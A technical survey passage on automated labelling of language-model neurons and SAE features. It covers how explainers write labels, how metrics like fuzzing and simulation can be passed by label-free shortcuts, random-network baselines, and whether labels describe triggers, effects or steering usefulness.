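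The choice of explainer can make a large difference. To measure *generative accuracy*, He and colleagues had a language model write new texts from each label alone, then checked whether those texts activated the feature. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the default labels scored 21 out of 100, the GPT-5 labels 39 and the Claude labels 40. In one layer of the larger Gemma 2 27B, however, GPT-5's labels scored slightly below the default ones, so a stronger explainer doesn't guarantee a better label. Someone who looks up a single feature should therefore check which model wrote its label and compare the label with the snippets.

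### Writing better labels

The easiest improvement is to choose better snippets. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each feature. They either chose the snippets with the strongest activations or sampled from the whole range of activations. With only the top snippets, the explainer labelled one feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. With the wider sample, it added cushions, zones, "buff" and the television character Buffy. The wider label scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrow one.

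The wider sample can also obscure the pattern. For a feature about food and leftovers, the top snippets produced a label with a detection score of 0.89, while the wider sample produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. On average, though, labels from the wider sample scored slightly higher, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 against 0.73. Using 40 snippets instead of 10 raised the median from 0.73 to 0.76, and using 60 raised it no further.

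The prompt's format affected GPT-3.5's explanations more than GPT-4's. Bills and colleagues had put an activation value after every token, which made the text hard to follow. Lee and colleagues instead gave the explainer plain excerpts, with a list of the most active tokens underneath. This cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959 and raised GPT-3.5's average simulation score from 0.17 to 0.21. GPT-4's score was 0.17 with either format, so the main benefit there was the lower cost.

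Another approach is to write many labels for each neuron and keep the best. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For one neuron, their explainer's labels included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and one about word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. The second label correctly describes a pattern that is easy to miss, because the snippets were in several languages and on unrelated subjects.

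Extra attempts bring diminishing gains, so Choi and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned it on the best label for each neuron. Without fine-tuning, the model would need about 150 attempts per neuron to match what the fine-tuned model achieved with 50. To make so much scoring affordable, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model as the simulator. The total cost was about $0.046 per neuron.

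These labels scored higher than a human expert's. One of the researchers labelled 100 neurons from the same snippets, and could check the score and revise each label before submitting it. On new text, the expert's labels averaged 0.55 and the automatic labels 0.61. The simulator had been trained on labels in the automatic explainer's style, which might have favoured the automatic labels. But when Choi and colleagues repeated the test with an ordinary Llama 70B model as the simulator, the automatic labels still scored higher, at 0.38 to the expert's 0.34. Because changing the simulator lowered the score of the same automatic labels from 0.61 to 0.38, any comparison with the 0.151 average from 2023 is unreliable.

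If all the labels in a batch share the same mistake, picking the best one won't fix it, but a counterexample can. OpenAI reported higher scores when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its label and revised the label based on the neuron's activations on them. For the invented royalty neuron, GPT-4 might test the label "male rulers" with a sentence about a queen and, if the neuron is active on it, change the label to "royalty".

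Counterexamples are most useful when they are similar to the text that activates the feature. Random text is too easy, because a scorer can use almost any label to tell a passage about a Strauss waltz from a tax form. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For example, if the "Austria-Hungary" feature is inactive on a passage about the Ottoman Empire, the label "old European empires" is too broad. Ma and colleagues also split each label into components, so that it can describe a feature with more than one meaning, and refine it over several rounds by exploring a tree of alternatives. They report that both changes improved the labels, and that the closer counterexamples exposed biases in existing methods. In some newer systems, an agent does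 all the guessing, testing and revising.

Meng and colleagues used labels from Neuronpedia to train an explainer that labels a feature from its direction alone. Because the Neuronpedia labels vary so much in reliability, they first used a language model to discard those that were vague or that the snippets didn't support. They then counted how often the explainer's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for features it had not been trained on. Labels from an explainer with 27 billion parameters agreed for 56.1% of a strictly filtered sample from layer 16, while those from one with a billion parameters agreed for only 6.7% at layer 22 of its own, smaller subject model. Meng and colleagues point out that agreement isn't the same as accuracy, because the Neuronpedia labels are themselves guesses from snippets.

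He and colleagues also give their explainer only the direction and begin with Neuronpedia labels, but then train it on the feature's behaviour. The explainer writes several candidate labels for a feature, another language model writes texts to match each one, and the subject model processes the texts. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its texts. The explainer then learns to prefer the higher-scoring of two candidates. After one round of this training, it writes new candidates for a second round. The trained explainer's labels reached a generative accuracy of 46 on the layer of Gemma 2 9B where Claude's labels had reached 40.

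For one feature, Neuronpedia's default label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about HTML buttons fits that label but didn't activate the feature. The trained explainer's label named the programming language Dart and several of its components, and a text based on it produced an activation of 135.5, above the previous maximum of 80.6. The training method rewards labels like this one for naming a strong trigger but gives no credit for covering the feature's weaker activity, so a label can earn the full reward and still leave out much of what activates the feature.

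## What a high score shows about a label

A label's score is evidence about the label only if the scorer needed the label to earn it. In the SAEBench test, where ten of the 14 sequences are random text, a scorer can get about 0.71 by always answering "inactive". *Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by giving the two kinds of text equal weight:

$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of active texts accepted} + \text{share of inactive texts rejected}).$$

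Always answering "inactive" now scores ½(0 + 1) = 0.5, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy can also differ between labels that have the same plain accuracy. Suppose two labels each lead to 12 correct predictions out of 14, for an accuracy of 0.86. If one label's errors are two missed active sequences, its balanced accuracy is ½(2/4 + 10/10) = 0.75. If the other's errors are two false alarms, its balanced accuracy is ½(4/4 + 8/10) = 0.90.

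Balanced accuracy doesn't help if the active and inactive texts differ in some way that has nothing to do with the label.

### Passing the test without the label

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for *explanation-free rules*, which answer the test items without using the label or the text. Such a rule can use only how the software built the items: token positions, which tokens are marked, and which snippet each token belongs to.

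The clearest case is fuzzing, where the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a snippet fit the label. Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for features of GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model. Each test has 20 snippets that activate the feature and five that don't, and the software marks the two kinds differently:

- In an activating snippet, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the snippet's maximum.
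- In a non-activating snippet, it marks $n$ tokens at pseudo-random positions, where $n$ is the average number of active tokens in the activating snippets, rounded up.

Weakly active tokens count towards $n$ but get no mark in the activating snippets. Suppose the "Austria-Hungary" feature has a value of 6.2 on "Strauss", 1.5 on "waltz" and 0.6 on "by". Only "Strauss" passes the 30% threshold of 1.86, so the snippet gets one mark even though it has three active tokens. If the other activating snippets are similar, every non-activating snippet gets three marks. Anyone who knows this can tell activating snippets from non-activating ones by counting marks.

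In the stored tests, non-activating snippets averaged 3.6 marks and activating ones 1.9. Chen's main rule answers "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from $n$. Because that rule requires $n$, Chen also tried one that doesn't. It answers "yes" whenever a snippet has fewer marks than the snippet with the most marks in the same test. The table compares the balanced accuracy of both rules with that of the language models that had read the labels.

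| Fuzzing tests | Rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | Count marks, knowing $n$ | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | Count marks, not knowing $n$ | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 new features | Count marks, not knowing $n$ | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | Count marks, knowing $n$ | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | Count marks, not knowing $n$ | 0.837 | 0.794 |

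Chen found the rule that isn't given $n$ after looking at the first 500 features, which could have inflated its score. He therefore fixed the rule, registered the test in advance and ran it on 500 new features, where the rule again beat the language models. The Gemma result for this rule is unresolved because it comes from only 27 scoring runs, and the uncertainty interval for the difference runs from −0.134 to 0.171.

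Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. He ran a version of the scoring software on the 2,030 stored runs he used, and it reproduced the order of the items in every one. That makes a mistake in the reconstruction unlikely, although nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version it ran.

Other tests have similar flaws. Paulo and colleagues released software for fuzzing, and its current version marks the same position in every non-activating snippet. In Chen's rebuilt items, only 4.3% of activating snippets had a mark there, so answering "yes" whenever that position is unmarked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. SAEBench shows its sequences without marks, so no rule based on marks works on it.

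Simulation scoring also has shortcuts that don't use the label. Neuronpedia usually centers its GPT-2 snippets on the strongest activation, which is exactly in the middle of 91.3% of the activating snippets. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all the others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. In the data that OpenAI released with its GPT-2 XL labels, each neuron's file starts with the five most strongly activating excerpts. Predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere scored 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the file, so it can't have used this shortcut, but the comparison gives an idea of how easy it is to reach a correlation of 0.160.

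### What counts as evidence that the scorer used the label

Chen proposes that researchers report the best explanation-free rule next to every score, and repeat the test with a *shuffled label*, one that belongs to a different feature. Let $f$ be the scorer, $e$ the real label, $\tilde{e}$ the shuffled one and $\mathcal{G}$ a set of explanation-free rules chosen in advance. A score is evidence about the label only when

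$$\text{score}(f; e) > S_{\mathcal{G}} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(f; \tilde{e}) \le S_{\mathcal{G}}, \qquad S_{\mathcal{G}} = \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \text{score}(g).$$

The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition because 0.838 is less than 0.969. The second condition detects a scorer that does well regardless of the label.

A scorer can meet both conditions on better test items. For 49 of the GPT-2 features, Chen cut new windows of 64 tokens from web text, with the strongest activation at a random position. Always guessing the same position now scored only 0.015, even when the best position was picked afterwards. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the real label, and 0.013 when it had a shuffled one. Llama 3.1 8B, an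 open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. The labels therefore contain information about when the features are active, and language models can use it.

The counting rule's success doesn't prove that a scorer used the same shortcut. Chen checked this by giving each non-activating snippet the mark pattern of an activating one, which reduced the rule's score to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B's average score changed by only 0.001 on these items, so it had apparently been judging the marked words. There is stronger evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash used the shortcut. It accepted activating snippets 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Those snippets may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate on them fell by less than four points.

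Chen also did not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. If a shortcut raises every feature's score by a similar amount, the order stays the same. Jev's scores on the old snippets and the new windows ranked the 49 features similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.732. Jev scored higher on the old snippets, but a further experiment traced the difference to their shorter length rather than to the centred activation. These results are only weak evidence that the rankings are sound, since they come from one scorer and one SAE. To check whether his test could detect a distorted ranking, Chen planted a shortcut in some of the features. This raised the scores but hardly changed the order, so the test's sensitivity is still unknown.

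### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A score that depends on the label can still be high for a bad label if the metric is poorly chosen. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The label "animal" gets a perfect score for *recall*, the share of active inputs that fit the label, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. The label "dog" gets a perfect score for *precision*, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron. Neither measure alone can identify "pet" as the correct label.

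They turned this into two tests for metrics. Each starts with the set of inputs that fit the correct label. The *missing labels* test removes about half of them at random, as if the label were too narrow. The *extra labels* test adds about as many random inputs as there already are, as if the label were too broad. A sound metric should give the altered set a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues passed a metric if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They required this both for real neurons in vision and language models and for idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. These are some of the results for real neurons:

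| Metric | Score fell when the label was too narrow | Score fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Correlation, top-and-random excerpts | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99% | 100% |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed, including correlation and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Balanced accuracy failed because it barely drops when a rare feature's label is too broad. Suppose a feature is active on 10 snippets out of 10,000, and its label fits those 10 and another 10. The label is wrong half the time it applies, but its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + 9,980/9,990), or 0.9995. Its F1 score is 0.67. Most SAE features are at least this rare, so tests based on random inactive text will tend to favour broad labels.

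The tests also show flaws in two scoring procedures, one from early labelling work and one from recent work. Bills and colleagues' top-and-random scores overrepresent strongly activating text, so they behave like recall. Methods that use a language model to write new texts from the label have the opposite bias. They leave out activating texts that the label doesn't cover, so they favour narrow labels, such as the one that named components of the Dart programming language.

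Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric. Ordinary correlation passes both, but on Neuronpedia's centred snippets a rule that doesn't use the label still scores 0.732, so the test items need to be good as well as the metric.

### Features of random networks

Even an accurate label may describe something the subject model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, though the gap was larger in the smallest models.

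A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still processes the same word consistently. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on "river" and almost nothing else, and "the word 'river'" would be an accurate label for it. Heap and colleagues removed this consistency in a control by giving a word a new random vector each time it occurred, and the control's scores were close to chance.

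They also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The fuzzing scores didn't reflect this difference.

A high average score therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found something the model learned in training. The labels may still accurately describe when the features are active, and some features of trained models may well be learned concepts. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every SAE with one trained on a random network and measuring how abstract its features are.

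*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a different comparison, in which the subject model is normal but part of the SAE is random. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. In one baseline, training could move each direction only slightly, so that its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. Labels for this SAE scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. Each feature was active in half of its 100 test sequences, so guessing would score 0.5.

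These results are strong evidence that a high label score doesn't validate the directions an SAE has learned, but weaker evidence that random features get good labels. A cosine similarity of 0.8 still leaves room for a substantial learned component, and this baseline's encoder was free to learn when each feature should be active, which is what the labels describe. In another baseline, the encoder's directions were random and fixed, and training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. Only about 30% of that baseline's features had labels scoring above 0.7. The paper presents its findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs.

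### How much the settings matter

Researchers who label the same features can get different scores because they used different text, different random snippets or a different explainer. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied these choices one at a time for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and also reworded the labels. They then calculated the *intraclass correlation coefficient*,

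$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance from lasting differences between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same feature's score from run to run. An ICC near 1 means that features keep their relative scores. Suppose one feature scores 0.9 and another 0.6, and in the next run they swap. The average is 0.75 both times, but neither run reveals which feature has the better label, and the ICC is low.

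The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second. Van der Ben and colleagues regard anything below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of snippets | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

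Detection is the most stable of these scores overall. Fuzzing scores change a good deal when the label is merely reworded, which is a problem for a test meant to measure the label's meaning. The most worrying row is the random draw, because the choice is arbitrary and papers rarely discuss it. With simulation or detection, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random selections would. Anyone who picks a few features for closer study because their labels scored well in a single run may be picking them by luck.

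The low values for different collections of text are harder to interpret. A feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on code, so it may be correct for its label to score differently on each. But scores also changed between the Pile and C4, two broad collections of mostly web text, which suggests that part of the variation is noise.

The design of the SAE mattered much less than these settings. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Averages over many features were steadier than individual scores. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four collections of text. But the differences between types of SAE are also small. Karvonen and colleagues note that automatic label scores have not reliably distinguished them, so a gap of two or three hundredths between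 two papers could easily come from their settings.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several random draws before reaching conclusions. They used one scorer, one layer of each model and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Their method measures only whether scores are repeatable, so a shortcut present in every run, such as the number of marks in a fuzzing test, would make scores look more stable without making them more meaningful.

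### Finding the intruder

Low scores are ambiguous too, because the problem may lie in either the label or the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by testing the feature without a label. In their *intruder detection* task, a person or a language model sees five snippets, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the odd one. For the "Austria-Hungary" feature, the snippets might mention a Strauss waltz, paprika, the two crowns, the Habsburgs and a parking fine. The judge can pick out the parking fine without deciding whether the other snippets are about Austria-Hungary or Central European culture.

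Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy across the features correlated closely with theirs (Spearman correlation 0.85) but was usually lower. This correlation is higher than the 0.69 between fuzzing scores and human judgement, but agreement is easier here because the people and the language model did exactly the same task.

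The four activating snippets always had similar activation strengths. People found the intruder 78% of the time on the strongest activations, and accuracy was lower on weak ones but still well above chance. Paulo and Belrose then tried a version in which all five snippets activated the feature and the intruder differed only in activation strength. When four snippets came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Strong and weak snippets would be harder to tell apart if most features had a single meaning that was either present or absent. A label based on a feature's strongest snippets may therefore fail to describe its weaker activations.

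Intruder detection could also have shortcuts. The highlighted tokens are the active ones in the four activating snippets but random ones in the intruder. Highlights on unrelated words might reveal the intruder, so the task needs an explanation-free baseline as much as fuzzing does. Intruder detection also can't establish that a feature is a meaningful unit of the model, since even random directions in BERT had top sentences with a recognisable pattern.

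In labelling, the intruder test mainly helps explain low scores. If people can easily find the intruder but the label scores badly, the explainer probably missed a pattern, and a better explainer or more snippets might fix the label. If people can't find the intruder either, the feature may have no clear pattern.

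## What triggers a feature and what the feature does

A labeller usually receives only text that activates the feature, so its label can misdescribe the feature's activity on other text and usually leaves out the feature's effect on the output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a definition of representation that covers both activity and effect. Under this definition, a part of a model represents a concept if it is reliably active when the concept occurs in the input, and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before.

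### Testing GPT-4's most confident labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested how well GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons describe both what triggers a neuron and what the neuron does. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that, by their count, had a simulation score of at least 0.8, so the tested labels should have been among the best.

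Their observational test treats a label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the label and on nothing else, and measures the label's precision and recall. To test precision, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the label. They found errors of both types:

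| Label | Fits, and the neuron is active | Fits, but the neuron is inactive | Doesn't fit, but the neuron is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved" | A sentence about Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | "in Cuba in 1959" | "re-entry in 2003" | A sentence about revamping a website |
| Reflexive pronouns | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" | A sentence about twisting a doorknob |

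Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the test inputs that fit their labels, and half of the inputs that activated them didn't fit the label. The labels still contained real information, since the real pairs of labels and neurons had an F1 score of 0.56, compared with zero for random pairs.

A label with such errors can still get a high simulation score, because the simulation test used five strongly activating excerpts and only five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label loses points only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get full marks.

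Vague wording makes precision harder to measure. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". Someone who reads "mentions of pizza and related food items" can't tell whether the neuron should be active on pasta. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test, but people who use the labels still have to guess what they cover.

The interventional test checks whether the model uses the neuron as its label suggests. Suppose GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". Researchers run the prompt again, but replace the neuron's value with the one it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to "2001". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer.

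Huang and colleagues applied this test to groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times or locations, on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how well the relevant labels scored, and swapped larger and larger shares of them. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than the neurons whose activity best tracked the concept.

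Part of the problem was the choice of neurons as the unit, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. But the labels were also part of the problem, since choosing neurons by their activity worked much better than choosing them by their labels, although the activity method had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves. The labels also date from 2023, and current explainers and subject models may do better.

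### Wrong labels and unreliable features

SAE features can have wrong labels too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) looked, for each of 113 classification tasks, for the single feature of a Gemma 2 9B SAE that best solved it, and had GPT-4o label that feature. One task was to recognise places in Italy. The best feature had an AUC of 0.989, meaning a random Italian example had a higher value than a random non-Italian one 98.9% of the time. GPT-4o labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". The snippets used for labelling may have come from papers by Italian authors, which would make the mistake understandable, but a search of the labels for "Italy" would have missed the feature.

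Another feature identified clickbait headlines with an AUC of 0.967. GPT-4o labelled it as events, activities or items in particular settings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled it as travel and tourism, with no mention of clickbait in either label. But a high AUC doesn't prove that a feature represents the category. Kantamneni and colleagues also found a feature that "solved" several tasks because the two classes differed in length.

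A third feature seemed to have the right label, "references to specific rooms in a house, particularly living rooms and parlors". It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English text, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. When they translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, the feature was less active on every translation than on the English phrase, and it was inactive on the French one.

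In cases like this, either the label is too broad or the feature is unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test features without using labels. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the probability that it is active on text similar to text known to activate it. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini receives 15 snippets that activate it and writes ten similar texts. If the snippets are about watermelons, a new text might be about someone who craved watermelon during her pregnancy. The share of the new texts that activate the feature is the estimate of its sensitivity. In early experiments, Tian and colleagues also gave the model the feature's automatic label, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, they think because some labels were too general.

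They applied the test to an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they did not activate on at least half of the new texts. Twenty-three of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with snippets that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the snippets, close to the 83% for genuine activating snippets.

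Larger SAEs had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. *Feature absorption*, in which a general feature doesn't activate on cases that a more specific feature covers, may explain part of this. The averages over all features could be higher or lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often needed a longer context to activate. This removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs.

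### Labels based on effects and weights

The effect of even a perfectly sensitive feature can be hard to guess from its triggers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that is active on the word "primary". Strong steering with this feature makes the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school".

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to write labels from effects. The cheaper one, *VocabProj*, calculates the tokens that a feature promotes directly from its direction $v_f$:

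$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $w$ contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label. The other method, *TokenChange*, measures the effect while the model is running. Researchers set the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts, and the explainer receives the tokens whose scores changed most.

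Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with ordinary ones based on activating text. In their input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In their output test, the subject model continued prompts such as "I think" while the researchers amplified either the feature or one of two random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of continuations matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

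Ordinary labels usually did better on the input test, and effect-based labels did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining all the evidence generally gave the best results on both, although a set of labels that Choi and colleagues had selected for their simulation scores remained the best on the input test. For Gemma 2, the combined labels improved on the best single method by 6% to 10%. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence together tended to work best for describing triggers, and joining the finished labels worked best for describing effects.

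Combining the two types of label can help explain a feature that neither explains alone. For example, one feature activates on text about competition in business and finance, but it promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two types of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features and described different aspects that fit together for 23%. The effect-based label was more general for another 23%, and there was no clear connection for the remaining 13%.

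Effect-based labels can also help with "dead" features, which ordinary labelling can't describe because no text in the researchers' collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses to write up to 1,600 prompts per feature. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features tested in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. A feature counted as activated if a single prompt worked, so this is good evidence that many "dead" features can be active, but weak evidence that their labels are accurate.

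*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) studies both triggers and effects from the weights, without any text or explainer. Comparing a feature's encoder direction with the model's input-token vectors gives the tokens most likely to activate the feature. Comparing its decoder direction with the unembedding matrix gives the tokens it promotes, as in VocabProj. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, these include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

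About a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens like this. The exact share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting examples. To check whether the features really affected these tokens, they set features to zero while the model ran. Setting a feature with coherent tokens to zero changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. For comparable features without coherent tokens, the median was between 0.02 and 0.13.

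Whether a feature has a clear trigger or a clear effect can also depend on its layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early-layer features matched particular input tokens but promoted no coherent group of output tokens. Many late-layer features promoted a coherent group of output tokens but matched no particular input tokens. A label based on effects would therefore be a poor choice for many early features.

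A list of tokens can't fully describe some features. Liu and Deng found features that influence attention in the next layer, either by changing what a position attends to or by making later positions more likely to attend to it. Removing such a feature changed attention far more than removing a comparable one. An accurate label would have to describe how information moves, for example "directs attention back to the subject of the sentence". Neither the snippets that activate a feature nor the tokens it promotes show this directly.

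### Do higher label scores mean better steering?

People who search for a feature by its label often want to steer with it. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better label scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured label scores with SAEBench. To measure steering, they had a judge model rate whether the output contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

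The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better label score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The correlation was strongest for SAEs with the fewest active features and disappeared for those with the most.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, on a scale from 0 to 2. Label scores didn't predict which SAEs would improve most (correlation −0.069, with an interval that includes zero). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer best. Their data don't quite support this, because they measured each SAE's percentage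 improvement, and an SAE with a low starting score can improve a lot and still steer badly. They also compared whole SAEs, so we can't tell from this study whether a feature with a good label steers better than another feature in the same SAE.

Failed steering doesn't prove that a label is wrong, either. Ronge and colleagues found that steering results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how strongly they would have to steer with a feature without looking at its label. They based the prediction on how close the feature's direction was to those of other features.

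A feature's triggers and effects sometimes match. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a driving model with features that responded to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians that researchers had edited into images. Amplifying these features generally made the model brake harder. Such matches are probably easier to find in a driving model, where all three call for braking, than in a language model, which can continue a sentence about a red light in many ways.

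### When a feature is only a detector

A label that describes only what triggers the Italy feature, and not what the feature does to the output, can be enough for someone who just wants to find passages about Italy. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives some evidence that a feature's detection can be reliable even when its effect isn't. Munigety studied ten features of GPT-2 small, each most active when a particular person was about to receive something, as Mary is in "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to". The features still detected their names perfectly when the sentences were reworded, but removing a feature then changed the model's preference for the right name only about half as much (0.42, down from 0.89).

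This was a small test on an old model, and the detection task was easy. The sentences that a feature was supposed to reject didn't contain its name, so a simple word search would also have got a perfect score. A useful detector has to work on the kind of text people will use it on. The living-room feature would fail on French property listings, though nothing in its label suggests a problem.

Trigger-based labels are also not enough if the detector is meant to reveal something about the model itself. A feature that activates on text about deception might be active because the user pasted in a spy novel. To conclude that the model is planning to deceive someone, an investigator would also need evidence that the feature influences what the model does.

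Even for ordinary detection, a labelled feature may not be the best tool. Anyone checking a detector needs examples with known answers, and can use some of them to train a simple classifier directly on the model's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built from SAE features beat ordinary methods like this one on only 2.2% of their datasets.

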